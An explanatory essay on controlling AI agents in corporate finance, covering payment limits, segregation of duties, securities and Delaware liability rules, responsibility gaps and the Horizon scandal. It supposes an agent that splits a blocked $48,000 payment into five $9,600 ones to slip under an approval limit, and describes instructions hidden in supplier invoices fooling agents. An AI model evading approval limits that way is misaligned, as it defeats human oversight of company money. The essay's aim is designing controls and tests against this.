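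Some finance chiefs would give an agent much less authority. In CFO Upside's *Where CFOs Draw the Line on AI Authority*, Irina Berkon of Metallicus, which builds blockchain systems for financial institutions, says an agent that can prepare or initiate a payment should not automatically be able to approve and execute one. She would keep human approval or several independent authorisations for large or unusual payments. Kenneth Paqvalén of Aptitude Software, which sells accounting technology, wants a person to approve journal entries prepared by AI before he considers giving it more autonomy. Under either approach, the manufacturer would put "No" in the agent's last two columns, at least at first.

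### Controls on an agent that pays

The agent first needs its own account, which no person or other program uses. If it works through the finance manager's login, the records will show that she both prepared and approved the same payment, and nobody will be able to tell which actions were hers. KPMG warns that service accounts shared by several programs also weaken the audit trail.

The company should then give that account only the access it needs. The manufacturer's agent has to read orders, receiving records and invoices, and to create payments. It doesn't have to edit the supplier file, which holds the bank details. Uniqus Consultech recommends an alert whenever an agent tries to edit that file. The firm also recommends revoking a retired agent's credentials as carefully as a departing employee's, because a thief could use a forgotten account that still has payment rights.

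The people who configure the agent should be different from those who approve its results, as COSO recommends for AI systems generally. Uniqus compares an untracked prompt edit to an unauthorised program change written in English. Uniqus would also prevent project teams from relaxing an agent's limits themselves.

The limits have to operate outside the model. Paqvalén writes that controls should be part of the accounting process, "not left to a prompt". A model prompted to "Never pay more than $10,000" might misapply the instruction or follow a contrary one in a supplier's document. The payment system should reject a $12,000 payment from the agent's account whatever the model produces. A second limit at the bank would give some protection if the company's own settings are wrong.

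An approval gate stops the process until a person decides. For the gate to work, the approval must apply to one exact payment. If the finance manager approves $30,000 for a supplier but the agent can still edit the account number, the company may send a payment she never saw. The system should cancel her approval if the amount, supplier or account changes. She also needs the original documents and enough time to review the payment, since people often approve automated suggestions without examining them.

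Logs let the company reconstruct what happened. For systems that affect significant areas, COSO suggests recording prompts, outputs, system messages, the model version, its settings and any plugins. The company should also record the limits in force and the name of anyone who approved the payment. If it later discovers that one version misread German invoices, it can find every payment that version handled. The agent must not be able to edit the log, and the company should not accept the agent's own account of what it did in place of the log.

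Finally, someone must be able to stop the agent and reverse what it has done. KPMG recommends automatic circuit breakers, which halt an agent when its behaviour crosses a set limit, and a way for people to shut it down. Payments already queued at the bank may still go through, so the person in charge also needs a way to cancel them. An accountant can reverse a ledger entry by posting the opposite one, but a bank may be unable to recover money from a thief's account. The manufacturer could hold the agent's payments until four o'clock each afternoon so that staff have a few hours to cancel a bad one. Uniqus recommends that companies test suspension and recovery before an agent goes live. Companies also need staff who can still pay suppliers by hand.

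### Two agents built on one model

A company might try to restore segregation of duties by using one agent to prepare payments and another to approve them. Small finance departments would benefit most. CFO Upside reports that Garner Health, a healthcare company with nearly 750 employees, has only four accountants and uses Claude for work ranging from bank reconciliations to the monthly close. If two agents counted as two people, a team like that could divide its duties much more finely.

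A company can divide access between two agents. If the agent that creates payments cannot approve them, and the agent that approves them cannot create them, someone who steals the first agent's password still cannot pay himself. This protection works even if both agents use the same model.

But segregation of duties is also supposed to provide a second judgement and force a dishonest person to find an accomplice. Two agents running on the same model do this poorly because they can make the same mistake, as can two models reading one delivery note. Suppose an instruction hidden in an invoice has a 10 per cent chance of fooling the first agent and, when it does, a 90 per cent chance of fooling the second. Adding the second agent then reduces the chance of the instruction succeeding only from 10 to 9 per cent. The supplier may not need an accomplice either, because the same instruction can influence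 both agents.

KPMG similarly argues that a flaw in a shared model can affect every agent at once, whereas people's different perspectives provide some checks. It offers no test results, but the studies of correlated errors among language models are consistent with this argument. KPMG also notes that one agent may accept another's wrong output because its task does not include checking that output. Berkon adds that agents may not provide independent oversight if they share permissions or vulnerabilities. Even agents built on different models could share these.

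Defenders of the arrangement can reply that two people trained in the same office also share habits, and that the company can give the second agent different instructions and evidence. Different evidence helps most, because an agent that sees only the order, the warehouse's count and the proposed amount is not directly exposed to the supplier's hidden text. But that agent is then only comparing a few numbers, which an ordinary program can do more reliably.

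The company must also consider who controls the agents. If one administrator can edit both agents' prompts, he can make the first create a false payment and the second approve it. One person can then commit the fraud and hide it, even though the work is divided between two accounts. An orchestrator, an agent that assigns tasks to other agents, creates a similar problem if it can direct both of them. Uniqus warns that an orchestrator can end up starting, authorising and recording a transaction as well as controlling the money.

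Two agents that run on the same model should count as having separate access, but that alone should not count as segregation of duties. To rely on the segregation, the company should give at least one of the duties to a person or to a fixed program that neither agent can change. It should also ensure that no single administrator controls both sides.

### One invoice, five payments

The manufacturer receives a $48,000 invoice for the conveyor that doesn't run. The invoice agrees with the order and the receiving record, so the match passes. The amount is above the agent's $10,000 limit, so the finance manager should decide whether to pay. She would refuse until the supplier repaired the conveyor.

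Suppose an agent assigned to clear matched invoices submits a payment that the system rejects for exceeding an approval limit. The agent then tries five payments of $9,600 instead. People have long split purchases to avoid such limits, and a model could do the same without any intent to deceive, because smaller payments go through.

Each of the five payments is within the limit. The manufacturer also has a daily cap of $20,000 per supplier, which stops the third payment because it would bring Monday's total to $28,800. But by then the agent has already sent $19,200, and the cap resets overnight.

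| Attempt | Supplier's total for the day | $10,000 limit per payment | $20,000 daily cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, first payment | $9,600 | Pass | Pass |
| Monday, second payment | $19,200 | Pass | Pass |
| Monday, third payment | $28,800 | Pass | Block |
| Tuesday, third payment again | $9,600 | Pass | Pass |
| Tuesday, fourth payment | $19,200 | Pass | Pass |
| Wednesday, fifth payment | $9,600 | Pass | Pass |

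By Wednesday the supplier has the full $48,000, and the finance manager has lost her best means of getting the conveyor repaired. The cap delayed the payment by two days. It would have been more effective if the blocked attempt had frozen the supplier's payments until somebody investigated, because two payments of the same amount followed by a third is an obvious warning.

A better limit would apply to the whole debt. The system could add up all payments against one invoice and require the finance manager's approval if the invoice exceeds $10,000, however many instalments the agent proposes. A supplier could still avoid her approval by sending five separate invoices, so the system should also add up the invoices for each order. If there is no order, a person should approve the payment.

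The two original limits also miss several other problems:

| What happens | Why both limits pass it | What could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier bills $9,600 for goods that never arrived | It is one small payment | The match with the warehouse's record |
| The same supplier is on file twice | Each record has its own $20,000 cap | A cap for each bank account |
| A thief replaces the bank details of a real supplier | The amount and the supplier's name are right | A call to a known number and a hold on the next payment |
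| The agent pays $9,600 to each of 60 suppliers by mistake | No supplier gets more than $20,000 | A daily cap on all the agent's payments |

Uniqus recommends another automated check, which looks for duplicates by supplier, amount, reference and date. It would probably flag five identical payments with the same invoice number. If the agent changed each amount by a few dollars and gave each payment its own reference, a simple duplicate check could miss them.

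The last mistake in the table would cost $576,000 in a day. If the agent's ordinary payments come to about $70,000 a day, the manufacturer could cap the total at $100,000 and still leave room for busy days. The most it could lose is then roughly

daily cap × working days until someone notices

If nobody noticed the loss until the monthly bank reconciliation, about 21 working days later, it could reach $2.1 million. With daily reconciliation, the maximum is closer to $100,000. Reconciling more often can therefore reduce the possible loss as much as lowering the cap, without delaying legitimate payments.

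### A law that requires automated limits

American securities law already requires automatic limits on software that acts too quickly for people to supervise. In November 2010 the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, for brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give their customers access to one. Some brokers had been letting customers, such as hedge funds, send orders to exchanges under the broker's identifier without any checks. The broker was legally responsible for these orders but might not know about them.

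The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which adopted the rule, explains why a person watching a screen would not be enough. A trading program could send more than 1,000 orders a second. If it malfunctioned and kept sending orders for 300 shares at $20 each, a two-minute delay in noticing could let through 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

The rule therefore requires controls that reject orders before they reach the market. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), brokers must set credit limits for each customer and a capital limit for their own trading. Their controls must also reject orders with unreasonable prices or sizes, judged individually or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates. These controls correspond fairly closely to the manufacturer's daily cap, payment limit and duplicate check.

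One commenter on the proposed rule suggested counting only completed trades towards the limits. The SEC refused, because a program can send many orders before the first trade goes through. It did let brokers discount orders unlikely to result in a trade, provided they kept checking the accuracy of the models used to calculate the discount. The manufacturer should likewise count a payment when the agent submits it. If the cap counted only payments that the bank had completed, the agent could submit all five payments for the conveyor within a minute, before any of them counted towards the cap.

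The SEC also considered limits divided among several exchanges. A broker can split a customer's $1 million limit into $200,000 at each of five exchanges, but it can't raise the limit at one exchange just because the customer hasn't used the limit at another. Separate limits can also add up across a company's subsidiaries. If five subsidiaries each apply their own daily cap of $20,000, the agent can pay one supplier $100,000 a day.

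The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) lets brokers use manual checks only for orders that people handle entirely by hand. A floor broker who takes an order by telephone, writes it on paper and trades in person can rely on manual checks. If any electronic system helps execute the trade, the pre-trade checks must be automatic.

The broker must generally have direct and exclusive control of the limits. It may use another company's software if that company is independent of the customer, but only the broker may adjust the financial limits during the day. The broker must also review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. A payment agent and the team that runs it are in the same position as the customer, so neither should be able to raise the limits.

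The rule doesn't set dollar amounts, but the SEC's staff expect a broker to be able to show why it chose a limit and how that limit meaningfully reduces its exposure. According to FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026*, FINRA found firms that had set unreasonable credit and capital limits and had not documented a justification for them. The manufacturer could make the same mistake by applying its $20,000 daily cap to a supplier that normally bills $500 a month. A legal requirement also doesn't ensure that the limits work, since Knight Capital's runaway orders came after the rule had taken effect.

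The rule is a precedent for how to design limits, but it doesn't apply to a manufacturer's payments. Because those payments rarely need to go out within milliseconds, the manufacturer can use automatic limits for small ones and, unlike a high-speed trader, hold large ones for a person to review.

### Governing an agent like an employee

The consulting firm Bain recommends treating each agent like an employee, with its own identity, credentials and job description. Chandrasekhar and colleagues also suggest adapting the controls companies use for staff. If an agent exceeds its authority, the company can restrict its permissions, reconfigure it, suspend it or retire it, much as it would discipline an employee.

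Comparing a software agent to an employee is useful because companies already know how to delegate. They give a new clerk a low approval limit, watch her work and raise the limit when they trust her. If a company adds an agent to its schedule of approval limits, auditors can read the schedule without learning a new system, and managers have to say what the agent is for before they give it a login.

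However, FINRA points out that agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees, and may lack the transparency and predictability that ordinary supervision depends on. A clerk who receives an urgent midnight request to pay a regular supplier through a new foreign account will probably be suspicious, even if nobody has told her about that type of fraud. She also knows that the $10,000 limit exists so that her manager sees large payments, and that splitting the conveyor invoice would defeat that purpose. The company may have to spell out both points for an agent, and build controls for cases its instructions don't cover.

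Discipline also works differently for software agents. A clerk may behave honestly because she fears dismissal, but suspending an agent only prevents further harm from that agent. Other agents built on the same model may have the same fault. A clerk's good record is still relevant when she returns from holiday, but the company may learn little from an agent's record after the vendor replaces the model.

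The trade publication GRC Report rejects the employee comparison and argues that an agent built on a vendor's model, or running on a vendor's computers, is third-party software, so the company should investigate the vendor, negotiate contract terms on data, liability and service, and keep monitoring the product. This approach handles model updates better than a job description does. But a contract with the vendor doesn't determine whether the agent may approve a $9,600 payment. KPMG also warns that a standard service auditor's report may not cover the risks specific to agents.

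The company can combine the two approaches, using its rules for employees to decide how much authority to delegate and its rules for software to enforce the limits and control changes. It shouldn't rely on the agent to understand or respect those limits as a good clerk would.

Chandrasekhar and colleagues recommend testing agents with significant authority under realistic and hostile conditions, including attempts to expand that authority. The manufacturer could set up a fictitious supplier in a test copy of its payment system and send the agent a $48,000 invoice with a note asking for five equal payments. If the agent splits the payment, the manufacturer should correct the agent's instructions. If the money would also have gone out, it should correct the limits before the instructions.

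## Who answers for an output that nobody checked

Payment limits don't help when an agent understates a debt, because no money leaves the company. Suppose the manufacturer is a Delaware corporation with shares listed in New York. In October it starts using its model to read documents from its German subsidiary. In December a contractor overhauls the subsidiary's presses and submits a timesheet for "5.000" hours at $120 an hour. Germans use a dot to separate thousands, so the company owes $600,000. The model reads this as five hours, or $600.

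The agent's confidence score for the entry is 0.97, above the validated threshold of 0.95, so the agent posts the $600 without review. Company policy requires a person to review amounts above $50,000, but the software checks the misread $600 against that limit. In February the company reports a pre-tax profit of $4.6 million, about 15 per cent more than it earned. The contractor's invoice arrives in April, and the company has to correct its accounts publicly.

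The company has to answer for the error whatever its staff knew. American securities law requires listed companies to keep accurate books in reasonable detail, and the SEC can act against a company that breaks this rule even if it can't prove that anyone meant to mislead. An individual's liability depends much more on what they did before the error.

### The control owner

The controller, who runs the accounting department, is responsible for the control over accruals. He validated the threshold of 0.95 on American documents. Before the company added German ones, he should have tested the model on a sample of them, including some with large quantities. He should also have compared December's repair costs with the budget and with open orders, where a charge of $600 against an order for $620,000 would have been hard to miss.

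If he did neither, he was careless and will probably answer to his employer. Federal law also forbids knowingly falsifying a company's books or evading its controls, but someone who forgot how Germans write numbers did not falsify the books knowingly.

His position is much better if he asked for two weeks to test the German documents and the chief financial officer told him to go ahead without the test. In that case she took the risk, provided he had explained it to her. It also matters whether he had the means to do his job. If the agent posts 3,000 entries a month and he has no staff to sample them, he has little control over the entries, even though the company named him the control owner.

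### The officers who sign the accounts

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The chief executives of both companies claimed not to have known about the frauds. Three of the Act's sections matter here.

| Section | Who acts | What they state | Consequence of a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 302 | Chief executive and chief financial officer | The report is accurate as far as they know, and they have evaluated the controls | Civil action by the SEC |
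| 404 | Management and, at larger companies, the external auditor | Whether ICFR is effective at the year end | Civil action by the SEC; discipline of the auditor |
| 906 | Chief executive and chief financial officer | The report complies with the law and fairly presents the company's finances | If they knew it was false, up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine; if they also acted wilfully, up to 20 years and $5 million |

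Under section 302, officers certify the accounts only to the best of their knowledge. The chief financial officer didn't know about the timesheet, so that part of her certificate was honest. But she also certified that she was responsible for the controls and had evaluated them, and the Act doesn't limit those statements to what she knew. If nobody evaluated the control that posts accruals without review, she signed a false statement, and it would have been false even if every number in the accounts had been right.

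In 2014 the SEC charged the chief executive of QSGI, a small computer equipment company, and its former chief financial officer. Among other things, it alleged that the chief executive had signed a report saying he took part in the assessment of internal control over financial reporting (ICFR) when he had not.

Section 906 is harder to use because prosecutors must prove that the officer knew the certificate was false. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial for a false certificate. Several of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to a fraud of about $2.7 billion, but he said they had hidden it from him, and in 2005 a jury acquitted him. The manufacturer's officers face little risk under section 906 over one misread timesheet, unless somebody warned them about it before they signed.

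Many chief financial officers protect themselves by asking the managers below them to sign similar certificates. These certificates help if each manager has looked at independent evidence. If the controller signs because the system shows no exceptions, and the chief financial officer signs because the controller did, their signatures add no evidence about the timesheet.

Executives can lose bonuses over an accounting error even when they did nothing wrong. Under a rule that the SEC adopted in 2022, a listed company that restates its accounts must generally recover bonuses that its executives would not have earned on the corrected figures. If the chief financial officer received $90,000 because reported profit exceeded $4.5 million, and the corrected profit is below that, she would generally have to give the money back.

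### The directors' duty of oversight

Delaware's Caremark test for directors is named after a 1996 case about a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million to settle claims over payments to doctors. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the state's Supreme Court confirmed that directors are liable if they utterly fail to set up any system of reporting and controls, or if they set one up but consciously fail to monitor it. Either way, shareholders must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job.

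Most companies' charters excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness. *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023) explains that Delaware lets companies modify directors' duties only to a limited extent, primarily under section 102(b)(7) of its corporation law. A charter can use that section to excuse directors from damages for carelessness, but not for bad faith.

For two decades, shareholders' Caremark claims almost never got past the early stages. That changed with *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), about the ice-cream maker Blue Bell, whose products caused a listeria outbreak in which three people died. Managers had received repeated reports of contamination, but the board had no food safety committee and no procedure for receiving those reports, and its minutes showed no regular discussion of food safety. The Delaware Supreme Court let the claim proceed because food safety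 was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream.

*Hughes v. Hu* (2020) is closer to the manufacturer's problem. Kandi Technologies, which makes parts for electric vehicles, had to restate three years of accounts. Its audit committee met only when the law required, usually for less than an hour, and deferred to management. The court found it reasonable to infer that the committee was not really overseeing the accounts, and let the shareholders' lawsuit continue. A board can therefore fail the test even if it has all the usual committees.

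In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the court ruled that officers owe the duty too. Shareholders had sued David Fairhurst, the company's former head of human resources, for ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. The court held that an officer must gather information about his own area and report serious warnings to his superiors or the board, but is liable only if he acts in bad faith. It later dismissed the whole case because the claim belonged to the company and the shareholders had not shown that the board was unfit to decide whether to pursue it.

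If the manufacturer's internal auditors had told the chief financial officer in November that the model was misreading German numbers, and she had kept this from the audit committee, she would be at serious risk under the McDonald's ruling. If the committee had been warned and done nothing, the directors would be at risk too. Without a warning, a shareholder who sued would probably lose. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance describes a ruling on claims that Boeing's board ignored warnings before a door plug accident on an Alaska Airlines flight in January 2024. Such plaintiffs must allege specific facts pointing to bad faith, such as "conscious disregard" of a duty, and courts may not second-guess oversight decisions that directors made in good faith.

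No Delaware court had decided a Caremark claim about AI by May, according to Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026) in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*. They add that opaque systems make internal monitoring harder. Directors can argue that nobody could have foreseen the misreading, while shareholders can reply that the opacity was a reason to insist on tests and samples. The CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026) argues that directors don't have to understand how a machine-learning model works, but must try in good faith to have it validated and supervised.

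The audit committee should know which entries the software posts without review, what error rate management tolerates, and who measured the actual rate. It should get that information regularly, and the minutes should show that it followed up on bad results. The law firm Akerman's *Operational AI Washing* describes the board record as the main evidence for both the plaintiff and the company. A committee that asked good questions but kept no record of them may be unable to prove in a lawsuit that it asked them.

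### Whether directors can rely on software

Directors can't check the ledger themselves, and Delaware law doesn't require them to. As *AI In The C-Suite* (2026) explains, Section 141(e) says they are "fully protected in relying in good faith" on the company's records and on whatever its officers, employees or board committees present to the board. They may also rely on an outside person whom the company selected with reasonable care, on matters they reasonably believe are within that person's expertise.

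Software isn't an officer, employee or other person, so it doesn't fit most of the list. The best argument for including it is that the ledger is one of the company's records, and the section doesn't require a person to have typed the entries. On that reading, directors who relied on year-end accounts containing the $600 entry are probably protected, as they would be if a clerk had made the same mistake.

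A harder case is a director who asks a chatbot whether the company's controls are effective and votes based on its answer. Nobody presented that answer to the board. The model's developer is an expert in building models and has never given an opinion on this company's controls, which weakens any argument that the director relied on an expert whom the company chose with care.

Having an officer present the output would solve the formal problem, but the board might still not have a report it could rely on. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), directors had approved the sale of their company after a 20-minute talk by its chief executive. The Delaware Supreme Court held that his talk didn't count as a report they could rely on, because he knew too little about the deal. By analogy, a chief financial officer who reads out an AI summary she hasn't examined gives the board nothing more reliable than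 the summary.

Under *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), a dispute over the severance pay of Disney's president, shareholders can defeat a claim of reliance by showing, for example, that the directors did not actually rely on the expert, did not reasonably believe that the subject was within the expert's competence, or missed something so obvious that ignoring it was grossly negligent. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog, informed reliance on experts, officers and vendors is likewise acceptable, but blind reliance is not. The reach of Section 141(e) is not entirely settled even for human experts. Uebler (2020), in *Reinterpreting Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law*, argues that it should also protect directors who have a personal interest in a decision.

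Section 141(e) was written because directors depend on other people. It allows this reliance because those people can be questioned and can lose their jobs. To add software to the list of sources directors may rely on, the legislature would have to decide what would replace questioning, perhaps independent testing.

### Boards that must declare their controls effective

Provision 29 of the UK Corporate Governance Code, which the FRC revised in 2024, asks the board to monitor the company's material controls and review them at least once a year. The annual report should describe the review, declare whether the controls were effective at the balance sheet date, and list any that were not and what the company is doing about them.

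The Code's declaration covers more than Sarbanes-Oxley does, because it includes operational and compliance controls as well as controls over the accounts. It is also much less strict, because companies can depart from the Code if they explain why, no auditor has to give an opinion on the declaration, and no officer risks prison for it. Each board decides which of its controls are material, though the FRC's guidance includes new technologies such as AI among the risks to consider.

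The provision applies to financial years that began on or after 1 January 2026, so companies whose financial year is the calendar year will make their first declarations in early 2027. Those reports should show whether boards treat automated posting as a material control. If the manufacturer were listed in London, its board could honestly have declared in February that the accruals control was effective, and would have had to explain in the next report why that declaration was wrong.

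COSO's *Corporate Governance* contains 12 principles to help directors judge whether their governance model is still fit for purpose, according to RSM's *COSO issues guidance on GenAI, governance and decision confidence* (2026). Like COSO's other papers, it is voluntary.

### The auditor and the vendor

The external auditor promises only reasonable assurance, so a missed error does not by itself mean the audit was bad. The PCAOB requires due professional care and scepticism. When planning the audit, auditors must consider recent changes in the company's operations and controls, such as the October switch. They must also assess how far IT is involved in preparing the year-end accounts, and whether the board or audit committee understands and oversees financial reporting.

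An auditor who learned of the switch could have tested the model on German documents, or looked for missing debts directly. Auditors routinely examine bills that arrive shortly after the year end, because some belong to the old year. That wouldn't have worked here, because the contractor didn't send his invoice until April. Checking a list of large open orders might have worked, because the company had ordered $620,000 of work and recorded almost none of it.

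Investors who sue an auditor under the main federal anti-fraud rule have to prove more than negligence, as the US Supreme Court held in *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976). The audited company can sue for negligence, but the auditor will reply that the company's own staff caused the error. The PCAOB can discipline a firm for a poor audit even if the accounts turn out to be right.

The vendor is liable mainly under its contract. In a typical software contract, the vendor promises that the product will work roughly as described and caps damages at about a year's fees. If the manufacturer pays $60,000 a year and the restatement costs it $2 million for lawyers, accountants and extra audit work, the vendor will cover at most 3 per cent of the loss. It may owe nothing if it told customers in the documentation to set the number format for each country.

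A higher cap would be expensive. It may be more realistic for the company to insist on access to logs, notice of new versions and help with investigations, so that it can at least find out what happened.

### Does a learning machine leave a responsibility gap?

Suppose everyone did these things properly, and the model still misread one timesheet in a way that no reasonable test would have revealed. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines make such cases unavoidable. We hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they know how it will behave and can control it. The maker of a learning machine can't predict its behaviour, because the behaviour depends on data it receives later, and the operator can't predict it either. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines or accept that sometimes nobody is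 responsible for what they do.

One reply is that people are responsible for taking a risk even if they can't predict the result, as when a driver sets off with worn brakes. The controller didn't know how the model would read "5.000", but he knew he hadn't tested it on German documents. Sven Nyholm (2018) argues that automated systems usually work under people who set their goals and can change or stop them, and that these people are therefore responsible for the systems much as a manager is for a team.

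This answers Matthias only when somebody was careless. If the company took every reasonable precaution, it is hard to say what anyone should apologise for. But the same is true of accidents that involve no learning machine, such as a careful clerk misreading a document once in ten years. Someone can also have a duty to explain and correct the error without being to blame for it. The manufacturer has to restate its accounts, and its executives may have to return their bonuses, even if nobody did anything wrong.

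Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) divide the problem into four gaps. People may be unable to find anyone to blame, those in charge may be unable to explain what happened, the public may be unable to get an account from officials, and the people who build and use systems may not recognise their duty to prevent harm. The last gap is probably the most useful for a company to focus on, because it can close that gap beforehand by making a named person responsible for preventing harm.

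Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, expects the law to change. He argues that at the extreme end of automation, managers' duties of loyalty and care matter less because managers have less discretion to abuse. A manager would come to resemble a trustee who protects property. The misread timesheet is a reason to doubt this, at least for now, because several people used discretion in deciding where to use the model and how much to test it.

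Madeleine Clare Elish worries more that the wrong person will be blamed than that nobody will. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system often absorbs the blame for its failures, protecting the technology and the organisation behind it much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open while a control panel light suggested that it had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it, but early accounts put much of the blame on the operators.

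In the manufacturer's case, this could happen to an accounts clerk who clicked "acknowledge" on a list of 400 automatic postings. Her name would be in the log, but the names of the people who decided to skip the German test might not be.

### Gaps in law, in evidence and in practice

"Nobody is accountable" can describe three problems. The first is a gap in law, where no rule makes anyone liable. Delaware companies create one deliberately when they excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness. Legislators can close the gap, but they might leave it open so that sensible people will still agree to become directors.

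A gap in evidence exists when someone is liable but nobody can prove it. If the manufacturer did not log changes to its threshold, it can't tell whether someone lowered it during the December rush, and a new statute wouldn't supply the missing record.

In practice, people may also escape the consequences even when the law and the evidence are clear. The manufacturer may not want to sue a vendor whose software it needs to close next month's books, and its board may not want to sue the chief financial officer it appointed. Directors seldom pay out of their own pockets, because companies indemnify and insure them. *AI Comes to the Board Room in a Black Box* suggests updating the usual indemnification terms to account for claims over AI.

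### The Post Office and Horizon

The worst known case of reliance on unreviewed accounting output involved Horizon, a system without AI made by the Japanese company Fujitsu. The state-owned British Post Office ran its branches' accounts on Horizon from 1999. Most branches belonged to subpostmasters, self-employed people who often ran a village shop as well. Horizon recorded each sale and payment and calculated how much cash and stock the branch should have. If the subpostmaster counted less, Horizon showed a shortfall.

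A shortfall could mean that money was missing or that Horizon's figure was wrong. In 2015, for example, a subpostmaster in Dalmellington, Scotland, tried to record a transfer of £8,000. The screen froze and she pressed the key several more times. Horizon recorded the transfer four times, for a total of £32,000, and showed a shortfall of £24,000, although no money was missing.

The Post Office treated such figures as debts and demanded that subpostmasters make good the shortfalls, which many did from their savings. Subpostmasters also had to accept Horizon's figures at the end of each accounting period to keep trading, so the records made them look responsible. Jo Hamilton, who ran a branch in Hampshire, watched a shortfall double as she followed the helpline's instructions. She pleaded guilty to false accounting after the Post Office agreed to drop a charge of theft.

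The Post Office could also prosecute people without the police or the Crown Prosecution Service, so it was the supposed victim, the investigator and the prosecutor. Before Horizon, it secured an average of six convictions a year against subpostmasters and staff. Computer Weekly's *Court rule that fuelled Post Office's prosecution rampage* puts the later increase at 766 per cent, which would mean about 52 a year. According to Lloyd's *Post Office scandal*, around 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted in all.

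Accused subpostmasters could rarely defend themselves because the Post Office and Fujitsu controlled the computers that held the evidence. Subpostmasters saw a total and a list of transactions, but not the error logs or the changes Fujitsu's staff could make remotely. Computer Weekly's *The cause of the Post Office Horizon scandal* points out that the bugs were not readily visible to the people they affected.

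Lee Castleton, who ran a Post Office branch in Bridlington, called the helpline 91 times about shortfalls in his accounts. When the Post Office sued him for about £25,000, he couldn't afford a lawyer. The judge held that because Castleton had signed the accounts, he had to prove them wrong. He lost in 2007, and the Post Office's legal costs of £321,000 made him bankrupt.

Seema Misra had a lawyer and an expert, but in 2010 a jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000 from her Post Office branch in Surrey. The judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. Shortly before the trial, Fujitsu had written a note about a bug that produced false figures in about 60 branches, but the Post Office did not disclose the note to her.

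In 2019, 555 subpostmasters won a civil case against the Post Office. The judge, Peter Fraser, found that errors in Horizon could have caused the shortfalls, and compared the Post Office's insistence that Horizon was reliable to a belief that the earth is flat. The Post Office had spent more than £100 million of public money resisting such findings, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions. It held that fair trials had been impossible because the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose problems, and that the prosecutions were an affront to justice. In 2024 Parliament passed an act that quashed most of the other convictions.

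A public inquiry led by Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, published the first volume of its report in July 2025. It covers what Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* calls the human impact of misused computer evidence. Williams concluded that Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the original version of Horizon could make errors. The organisation still "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

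English law already required prosecutors to disclose evidence that might help the defence, and claimants to prove a debt. The accused lacked evidence because the Post Office withheld it and they could not afford to force its disclosure. They were also the nearest human operators, in Elish's sense. Each was a named person who ran a till and signed the accounts, which made them easier to blame than a software bug.

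The people and companies further away have been slower to answer. Lloyd reports that the government had paid more than £1.7 billion to 14,000 people by 30 September 2026. But Fujitsu had still not set out how much it would contribute or when, according to a parliamentary committee chair quoted in LBC's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year*. Police are investigating individuals. Solicitors' regulators have referred a former general counsel of the Post Office to a disciplinary tribunal for allegedly failing to cooperate fully with the inquiry, rather than for the prosecutions themselves. *Legal regulators' Post Office probes "could fail" due to lack of powers* (Rose, 2026) reports that the board that advises on compensation is concerned about regulators' powers to investigate the lawyers involved.

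### The presumption that computers work correctly

English criminal courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Previously, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors who used a computer's output to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the output. In 1995, the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, consulted on dropping this test. Computer Weekly found that the Post Office's lawyers supported the change and called the existing rule "somewhat onerous". Parliament repealed section 69 in 1999, the same year the Post Office introduced its Horizon computer system.

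A defendant can rebut the presumption that the software was working. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), once the defendant shows that the software may have been faulty, the prosecutor has to prove that it was working. But Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* argues that a defendant without access to the system is unlikely to find evidence of a fault.

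The presumption's contribution to the Horizon convictions is less certain. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* says that, to its author's knowledge, nobody quoted the presumption in a subpostmaster's case, though it has been said, in effect, to reverse the burden of proof. Castleton bore that burden because he had signed his accounts, and Hamilton pleaded guilty. Abolishing the presumption would not have given either of them Fujitsu's error logs.

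The presumption also suits learned models poorly. They misread some documents even when nothing is broken, so a court that presumes a model was working correctly still knows very little about whether it read a particular document correctly.

The Ministry of Justice asked for views on the presumption in January 2025. It suggested that any reform should cover software that generates evidence, including accounting programs, fraud detection and AI, but not text messages, photographs or breathalyser readings. It was worried that reform could slow down the many ordinary prosecutions that depend on computer evidence.

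In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed using the Victims and Courts Bill to abolish the presumption that computers work correctly. Courts would have admitted computer evidence only if nobody challenged it, nobody reasonably could, or the court was satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew the amendment and put her trust in new court rules and guidance for prosecutors, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative who has long campaigned for the subpostmasters, had the impression that the minister preferred this approach. He also cited the minister's own letter, which described stricter approaches in France, Germany and India. In Germany, for instance, systems must meet formal test protocols before courts can rely on their output.

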